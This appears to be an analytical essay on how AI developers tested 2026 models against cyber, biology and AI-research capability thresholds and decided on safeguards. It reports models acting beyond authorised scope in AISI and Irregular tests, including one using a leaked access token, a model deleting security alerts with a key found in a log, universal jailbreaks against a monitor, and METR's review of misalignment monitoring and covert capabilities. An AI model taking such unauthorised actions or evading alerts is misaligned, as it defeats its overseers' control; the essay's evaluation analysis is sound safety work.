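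Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that neither kind of organisation is safer than the other. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to measure what they can really do. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which counted 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. OpenAI (2026) reports that in one of the Sol cases, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

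AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the wider internet. The tests began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

Irregular made a different mistake. It had meant to keep its capture-the-flag tests offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target in one puzzle happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

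Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in these and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but thought it needed purpose-built monitoring.

Cutting off a model's internet access is safer, but it can lower the model's score by removing a resource that attackers normally have. Monitored access to selected sites would be a reasonable compromise. OpenAI's rules for its own experts suggest another safeguard. People who aren't allowed to help the model can still watch it and stop it.

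### The limits of expert testing

Expert-led tests cover few targets, and a developer that chooses them may favor ones that suit its model, even unintentionally. To reduce this risk, the developer could list hardened systems in advance, test the model on several drawn at random and publish every result. Even ten targets chosen this way would be better evidence of whether the model can succeed against "many" systems than two successes from an unknown number of attempts.

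The resources these tests require are a less serious objection. Running 64 subagents at full capacity for 41 hours would take more than 2,600 agent-hours, and skilled people must also supervise. But the Frontier Model Forum considers such tests better evidence of real risk than automated ones, and few models need them because simpler tests can screen out weaker models.

The results also depend on the experts. A different team might choose another target, write a clearer prompt or stop a day earlier. Barring experts from contributing ideas removes one large source of variation, and comparing two teams that work separately could show how much remains. Expert opinions need to be interpreted more carefully than exploits. In some of OpenAI's biology tests, specialists tried the model on their own tasks and scored how much it would help a novice. They may misjudge this because they have forgotten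 what novices find hard.

When the experts work for the developer, their independence is also a concern. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who build it. OpenAI could go further by letting outsiders watch its expert-led tests or read the full transcripts, as it did for gpt-oss.

Repeating a discovery is difficult because the software's maker will fix the flaw, and later models may have access to reports of it. But a tester can keep the old version of the software and run earlier models on it offline, since their training data predates the disclosure. This would provide the missing comparison with Sol.

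Astra's exploits are also easy to recheck, although its discovery of them is not. OpenAI has reported the flaws to the makers of the affected software, who can test the exploits without relying on OpenAI's account. OpenAI is withholding the product names while systems may remain unpatched. Once most users have installed the fixes, it could name the products and publish the makers' confirmation, so that others could judge how well protected the two targets were.

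## Testing for biology and AI research thresholds

A working exploit shows directly that a model can attack a piece of software. Some capability thresholds can't be tested as directly, because they concern what people can do with a model or whether it can do their jobs. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and it reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it doubles the pace of AI progress. Testing the biology threshold in full would be unethical, and any doubling of AI progress would happen inside a company with no control group. Developers therefore combine tests of the model alone with uplift trials, and for AI research they have also asked their own staff for their judgment.

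### Expert cut-offs for biology questions

OpenAI assumes that the main barrier for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, including troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely write down. Its four tests for the High threshold consist of questions about these skills, and it bases the cut-offs on experts' answers.

Each question in SecureBio's virology test describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31% and treats it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It also uses the 80th percentile for the two open-ended tests. For the tacit knowledge test, the cut-off is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

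| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

These cut-offs are easier to interpret than one on a CTF suite, because a model above the 80th percentile has beaten about four in five experts. But the definition of High doesn't specify which expert a model must beat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses the average expert score of 22.1% on the same virology test.

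Some of the expert groups were also small; only 12 scientists took TroubleshootingBench. If they were a random sample of their profession, there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that none of them were in its top fifth, in which case the cut-off would be too low.

Astra passed TroubleshootingBench and failed ProtocolQA mainly because the experts' scores on the two tests differed. Astra scored 48% on TroubleshootingBench, where the cut-off was 36%, and 41% on ProtocolQA, where the cut-off was 54%. ProtocolQA introduces glaring errors into well-known published procedures, whereas TroubleshootingBench uses subtler errors in procedures that are not available online. The experts, unlike Astra, found TroubleshootingBench much harder.

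OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test, which it believes could be saturated, and TroubleshootingBench, which it believes may be close to saturation. That would leave two tests, one passed and one failed. The pass would not be a new kind of result, because models have beaten virologists at such questions since early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). OpenAI calls its High classification of Astra precautionary and accepts that laboratory studies may eventually change it.

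SecureBio's own tests of Astra show little progress on questions but more on longer tasks. Astra scored a record 57.8% on the virology test, just above the 57.4% Anthropic had reported for Mythos Preview five months earlier. It scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and lower on rare biological knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%).

On a test of rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. It also gave the first answer to earn full credit on both parts of SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening. SecureBio's experts doubted the answer's efficiency and reliability, so its practical value is uncertain.

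### Critical tests built on unpublished data

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without people. Questions with known answers are a poor test of this. OpenAI now asks models to predict the results of real experiments, and at least some of the data is unpublished.

| Prediction task | Cut-off | Astra's better result |
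|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra fell short of the cut-off on all four tests. It matched Sol on the virus-shell and coronavirus tests and did clearly better on the protein test, where Sol scored 0.30. The evolution test uses negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to mutations that later occur. If the figure is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, Astra gave those mutations about 1/24 of the probability needed to meet the cut-off (e^−3.18).

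OpenAI says these cut-offs are difficult to set. For the three new tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the evolution test. It calls the cut-offs preliminary and expects to change them.

Laboratory noise makes the problem worse, because repeated measurements of the same protein vary and even a perfect model can't predict them exactly. The protein test is scored by R², the share of variation in the results that the predictions explain. If 40% of that variation were measurement noise, the highest possible score would be about 0.60, the same as the cut-off, and a model could predict the protein's true values almost perfectly without passing. OpenAI doesn't report the noise, so it's hard to tell how reassuring Astra's failure is.

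On a related task, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with human results, a firmer standard than an expert's guess about 0.60. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had already given the task to 57 people from the American job market for machine learning in biology. They had to predict how well genetic sequences would work and then design better ones. Mythos Preview's average score beat three-quarters of these people on both parts but did not match the best of them on either. Anthropic treats this result as necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous sequences.

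OpenAI also retired two older tests. One was the protein-binding test whose variable name gave models a hint. The other asked models to design DNA sequences that bind to certain proteins, but it graded the sequences using another AI model's predictions. OpenAI feared that a higher score might come from copying that model's mistakes.

### What happened when novices entered a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of novices in a physical laboratory. The organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus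 from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave safety training but no scientific instruction, and the models ran without safety classifiers. Graders didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

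Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059), and the group with models finished about six days sooner on average. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that a model raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data.

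The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, doubling the odds of success would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and they had only a 36% chance of detecting that increase. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance would have required roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

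The trial also can't measure current models. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the evidence was more than a year old when OpenAI assessed Astra in September. Faster publication would shorten the delay, but cells would still take time to grow and novices would still need time to fail and try again. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk from leading models.

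A trial can still help developers decide how much help is too much, which the question tests leave open. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a future repeat of the trial would imply. They associated a fivefold improvement with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Such forecasts are speculative, and forecasters had overestimated success in the original trial, predicting 27% with models and 12% without. But if a cut-off were set as a level of improvement in a trial, a developer could at least debate it in terms of harm.

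### Why question tests and trials disagree

Novices gain much more from a model when the whole task can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of problems, some of which they had up to 13 hours to solve. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, they also outperformed experts who had only the internet.

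The bottom of that interval is just above 2.62, the top of the interval for the laboratory trial's pooled estimate. Accuracy on problems and success in a laboratory are different measures, so the studies don't contradict each other, but they lead to very different views of the risk. Someone who read only the question tests would expect a model like o3 to turn a novice into a capable virologist, yet nearly everyone in the laboratory trial failed, with or without a model.

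Some of the gap probably comes from the physical work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see how to keep a sample sterile or recognise healthy cells. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't spot. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with models placed their first orders sooner, but these errors meant they were no more likely to order the right things.

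Novices may also use models badly. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded a picture for analysis. However, participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so increasing use probably wouldn't have solved the problem by itself.

These explanations are likely to hold for different lengths of time. Better models should make fewer mistakes, and users need less skill with agents that plan and check their own work. The need for hands-on laboratory experience may last longer. I therefore expect the laboratory result to become outdated in stages, with planning and ordering changing first.

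In Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview for planning, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, each of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten using the older Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 in five runs on its own, so the biologists added little. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

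Such comparisons are fragile because the groups are small. The still older Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6, with 5.6 errors, perhaps because its users had four days instead of three. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos Preview helps with a catastrophic weapon. The median was 2, which means the model saves an expert a meaningful amount of time, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model crossed its threshold for known weapons and applied strong safeguards anyway.

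### When automated research tests stopped ruling anything out

In AI research, the concern is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic used to rule this out with a set of automated research tasks. Mythos Preview and the models just before it exceeded the top human marks on every task. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that a model falls short of the threshold.

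One task was to make a low-level program run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of expert work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 had reached 190-fold with the standard tools and 427-fold with experimental ones, so whether it passed the eight-hour mark depended on the tools it used.

Anthropic then had to rely more on its employees' opinions. In a February 2026 survey about Opus 4.6, reportedly none of 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that one respondent had never directly answered that question. METR also judged Anthropic's wider case inadequate.

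Employees are worth asking because they use the model on real research every day and see failures that a benchmark misses. But 16 people are a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and all answered no, as many as 17% of similar staff might have answered yes, by the bound for perfect scores. Employees also have a financial stake in the company, and they had to forecast the effect of tools that didn't exist yet.

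In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Mowshowitz objected to using a survey to clear the model after the formal tests had stopped working. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the system for making that decision had "broken down", though he considered other developers' systems worse. Anthropic itself describes reports from internal users as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

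The survey question also did not cover the other way of reaching the threshold, doubling the pace of progress. If a model made every researcher several times faster but could not replace the most junior one, the company could cross the threshold even though everyone truthfully answered no.

### Measuring the pace of progress

In its later system cards, Anthropic puts more weight on the pace of progress. It combines many benchmarks into an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and checks whether newer models are improving faster than the earlier trend. If overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up much. If it has, Anthropic must still work out whether the cause was AI or something else, such as more computing power. In April, it decided that Mythos Preview's above-trend gains had causes other than AI, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

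The estimates then rose quickly. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they went from at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in the Opus 5.5 card to about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model, and then to about 1.9 times once the data included unreleased models. An index built only on public models would have shown only part of the change.

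METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, including internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. That interval extends well below the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much that evidence narrows the range.

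Staff estimates of their own productivity are hard to convert into this measure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why. Capability grows through research and through more computing power for training. Suppose each contributes half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double total progress, research gains must then come three times as fast. Research in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally,

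research speed-up = √(labour speed-up × increase in experiment computing power)

With no extra computing power for experiments, a threefold research speed-up requires nine times as much effective labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times at first and perhaps ten times now, since the easiest discoveries are made first. This is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and the staff figure has the same weaknesses as the earlier survey. The calculation is more useful as a warning that progress hasn't necessarily doubled when a researcher feels twice as productive.

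Anthropic told investors in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has probably already met it.

### OpenAI's replacement suite

In July 2026, OpenAI replaced its saturated AI research tests with five that resemble real work. The new tests cover debugging experiments, speeding up programs for OpenAI's hardware, training a small language model, improving an existing model and competing in machine-learning contests.

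The debugging test has 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 bugs, and OpenAI reports that this is below its indicative threshold for High. The margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the test can't clearly show that Astra is below the threshold unless the threshold is above roughly 90%. Astra left only nine bugs unsolved, so the test has little room to measure improvement in its successors.

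The test of training a small model has more room because it rewards speed:

reward = (baseline time − model's time) / baseline time

A reward of 1 would require training a model in no time, so it is unreachable. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which is about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. In the test of improving an existing model, the reward is capped at 1 once the result matches the original developer's fine-tuned version, so even much better results don't raise the score.

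Astra outperformed Sol at training a small model, and OpenAI judged Astra below the High threshold overall. OpenAI cautions that success on one graphics processor doesn't show that a model can plan and run the training of a leading AI system. The caution is fair, but a company could still gain a lot from a model that does only the smaller experiments.

### METR's longer tasks

METR faced the same shortage of hard tests. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on longer tasks. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually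 match or beat the skilled people it tested, so those people's results can no longer show how far ahead the best model is.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, where models have more room to improve. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Testing these skills makes sense because a research team has to decide which questions are worth asking. But people must score the tasks, and the first task can't yet be used to rank models because none produced a useful evaluation.

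The level of a time horizon is also less certain than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This uncertainty matters a great deal to a developer with a threshold at a fixed level, though it hardly affects a forecast of the trend.

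Time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The exact ratios depend on how Naam converted the scores, and the workplace tasks are not a random sample because staff choose which ones to give to AI.

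OpenAI's own figures still indicate a large gap. In October, its agents independently completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A single time horizon averages over such differences, but a model meant to replace a research team would also have to do the jobs at which these agents are weakest.

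## Deciding whether the threshold is crossed

Even after testing, a developer may be unable to tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but it must still decide which safeguards to apply. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and leadership make that decision. In 2026 they twice applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out a capability. Under this approach, lighter safeguards require evidence that a model is safe enough for them, which saturated tests can rarely provide.

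### GPT-5.3-Codex: High without proof

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests that OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for High, so the results did not settle whether the model had crossed that threshold. OpenAI called the cut-offs on these tests "canary thresholds".

The other evidence was mixed. In one cyber-range scenario, the model worked out unaided how to exploit a server program. Earlier models had done this only when testers gave them the memory addresses. In another scenario, it set off alerts, then deleted them with a key it found in a log, where testers had accidentally left it. But it solved none of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, and it averaged 72% on Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

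OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold, but treated it as High anyway. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that paying ChatGPT users got the model immediately, while OpenAI delayed full API access, which would have let developers automate use of the model at scale. OpenAI also monitored conversations, sent some risky requests to a weaker model and required frequent users of high-risk functions to verify their identity. It offered $10 million in API credits for work on cyber defence.

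OpenAI was less cautious about its own use of the model. Its framework appeared to require protections against misbehaviour by a High model in any internal deployment. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and was meant to cover only High models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It had no robust test for that ability and no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had it. It therefore treated a lack of proof as a reason to restrict customers' use of the model, but not its own. OpenAI monitored internal use, though not in real time, and acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard.

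### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

With Astra, OpenAI restricted its own work first.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | A few days of preliminary results and expert assessments meant it could not rule out Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored all agentic use |
| 18 August | It was still gathering evidence about Astra's capability and alignment | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many smaller workloads |
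| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Announced limits on advanced hacking functions |
| 3 September | The system card set out the evidence | Released Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of hacking risks. But OpenAI attributed its slower pace partly to the classification and partly to the Hugging Face incident, which had involved other models and led to the two-week pause in training.

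OpenAI obtained the stronger evidence between the two announcements, mainly from expert-led tests in which Astra built working exploits for a browser and an operating system. It thus used the precautionary period to confirm what it had suspected, whereas it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as crossing the threshold only as a precaution.

The timing also suited OpenAI. Its framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Because OpenAI announced the designation and the adequacy of the safeguards together, Astra was never officially Critical without adequate safeguards. Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI delayed the designation for this reason, and it had already imposed many restrictions in August. Still, outsiders can't tell whether the date depended on the evidence or on when the safeguards were ready.

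Under the September limits, a small group of testers got Astra's advanced hacking functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a version with stricter refusals. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the hacking safeguards, this version refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra with tools, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says takes significant computing power.

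### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview without a threshold

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview for similar reasons in April 2026, although no capability threshold required it to. Its tests had shown that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that defenders could use this ability to fix software, but that attackers could also use it if the model were widely available. It therefore offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and its terms limited them to cybersecurity work.

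In a footnote, Anthropic stated that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview remained low in the areas the policy covers, so it could have released the model to everyone without breaking the policy.

Using its own discretion let Anthropic respond directly to what it had seen, without arguing over whether the targets were "hardened" or how many counted as "many". But a company can also lift a restriction it chose to impose, and outsiders have no written standard to hold it to. OpenAI's threshold provided such a standard, although its wording left a lot of room for judgement.

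The two companies also differed in how they handled internal use. In its first review of this kind, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version of Mythos Preview for signs that it might damage internal systems. It then made the model available to staff on 24 February, six weeks before announcing the restriction on customers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI put much more weight on the danger a model poses inside the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

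### Comparing the expected costs

A developer can compare the harm that safeguards would prevent with the cost of applying them needlessly. In the simplest version, it should apply them when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *H* is the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* is the burden of the safeguards, including lost sales and blocked work. The developer bears *C* whether or not the model has the capability, but the safeguards prevent this harm only if it does, so they are worth applying once *p* exceeds *C*/*H*.

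The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose releasing a model with the capability and no extra safeguards would add a 1% chance of an attack that causes $200 billion in damage, for an expected harm of $2 billion. A full package of monitoring and access limits would prevent 60% of that harm, so *H* is $1.2 billion. If the package costs $120 million, the developer should prefer it to doing nothing once *p* exceeds 10%.

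Developers can also choose cheaper safeguards. Suppose monitoring alone costs $12 million and prevents $600 million of harm, which is 30% of the total. The table shows the net benefit of each option.

| Probability of the capability | Monitoring alone | Full package | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$6 million | −$108 million | Neither |
| 10% | $48 million | $0 | Monitoring alone |
| 18% | $96 million | $96 million | Either |
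| 30% | $168 million | $240 million | Full package |
| 80% | $468 million | $840 million | Full package |

Monitoring alone is cheaper, so the developer should judge the full package by what it adds to monitoring. On that basis, the package is worthwhile only above 18%. The developer can therefore start monitoring on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before limiting access.

OpenAI has not attached a probability to the phrase "cannot rule out", so it could mean a 5% chance or an 80% chance. In the example, these call for different safeguards.

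It also shows when another test is worth running. In the earlier invented example, a pass on a saturated test raised the estimate only from 20% to 22%. The developer should apply the full package at either probability, so the pass doesn't affect the decision. A failure would lower the estimate to 2%, but a leading model almost never fails such a test. A harder test is more useful because the developer can't predict the result.

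*H* is the weakest part of the calculation. If the chance of an attack were 0.1% rather than 1%, the full package would break even against doing nothing only if the developer were certain the model had the capability. If the chance were 10%, the package would break even at a 1% probability that the model had the capability. Developers have little data on such rare events, so they shouldn't rely heavily on a precise break-even point.

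*C* and *H* also often fall on different people. A developer loses sales when it restricts a model, while hospitals, banks and the public would bear most of the damage from an attack. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore wait too long to restrict a model. This is one reason to commit to safeguards before a profitable model is ready for release.

### Why a developer might act early

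A developer can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary in a week, but it can't undo a severe attack. Hard tests also take time, so a developer that starts building safeguards only after those tests show that the threshold has been crossed must either delay the release further or launch with untested protections.

OpenAI's experience in February supports this argument. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a safeguard across many requests, against one of the monitors it planned to use with GPT-5.3-Codex. They found six that worked fully and 14 that worked partly. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that its other layers of protection would still catch offenders and that it could fix the gaps. It discovered these serious flaws on a model that might not have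 been High. If it had waited for proof that a model was High, it would have discovered them on one it knew to be dangerous.

Precaution also makes small score differences less important. A developer that applies safeguards to any model near the cut-off doesn't have to treat the three-point difference between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench as the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one.

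### Blocked defenders

As OpenAI acknowledged with Astra, restrictions also hinder people who protect computer systems, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI's February test results give some idea of how often this might happen. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitor caught 88.8% of the model responses it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. Ordinary traffic contains fewer dangerous requests, which would increase the share of false alarms, but also easier cases, which would reduce it, so the test's false-alarm rate can't be used as an estimate for real users.

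Lost defensive work changes the cost comparison in an important way. Defenders lose most when the model really does have the capability, so this loss, *D*, also depends on *p*:

*p* × (*H* − *D*) > *C*

If *D* is $480 million in the invented example, the full package breaks even against doing nothing at a probability of about 17% instead of 10%. If *D* exceeds *H*, the restriction does more harm than good at any probability. A developer can reduce *D* by giving vetted defenders access, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did. This works best for large organisations that are easy to identify. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may find it harder to qualify.

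### Labels that lose their meaning

If a developer labels every model it is uncertain about High, readers can no longer tell whether it found that a model crossed the threshold or applied the label as a precaution. OpenAI has used High for GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved none of Irregular's long scenarios, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved six of the ten and gained partial control of some hardened software. Both may need strong safeguards, but a reader who knows only the label would miss a large difference in ability.

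The caveat is also easy to omit. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'", as Goldman reports. The system card published that day says only that OpenAI could not be certain the model had reached that level.

A developer can avoid this confusion by reporting its judgement about the capability separately from the safeguards it has chosen. It might write that it considers a model 30% likely to meet the High threshold and is applying High safeguards. OpenAI came close to this with Astra when it announced first that it could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold, and later that the model had met it, but it didn't give a probability either time.

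### Classification that postpones measurement

Once a developer has applied the safeguards that a threshold requires, it has less reason to find out whether the model has crossed that threshold. Anthropic writes that it may analyse this question in less detail when it has the necessary protections in place, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment of risk.

This saves effort on the current model but makes the next decision harder. If OpenAI never establishes whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High, it can't use that model to calibrate a test for High. It also can't tell how many of its restrictions were needless, so its estimate of *C* doesn't improve.

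Precaution can interrupt testing. In August, OpenAI's stricter rules stopped some Astra evaluations as well as training until staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which limited the disruption. The Astra case shows that early classification doesn't have to replace measurement, provided the developer treats the classification as temporary and keeps testing.

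### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Precaution helps only if the safeguards work. If they are weak, a developer has to rely more on evidence that the model lacks the capability. METR's review of Anthropic's case for its models shows how much can depend on that evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes several claims to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether monitoring and other protections would stop them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this argument as the most formal of the report's three risk arguments.

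In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion as METR's best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

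The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's review. The criticism of the monitoring is more credible because it was based on the fuller internal version, but readers can't check the examples themselves.

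A simple formula shows why limited capability matters so much here:

risk = *c* × *m* × *f*

In this formula, *c* is the probability that a model can cause a catastrophe covertly, *m* is the probability that a model with that ability would try, and *f* is the probability that the safeguards would then fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *c* is 2%, *m* is 10% and *f* is 50%, so the risk is 0.1%. If *c* rises to 50% for a later model and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5%. A more capable model would probably also be better at evading safeguards, and if *f* rises to 90% as well, the risk becomes 4.5%.

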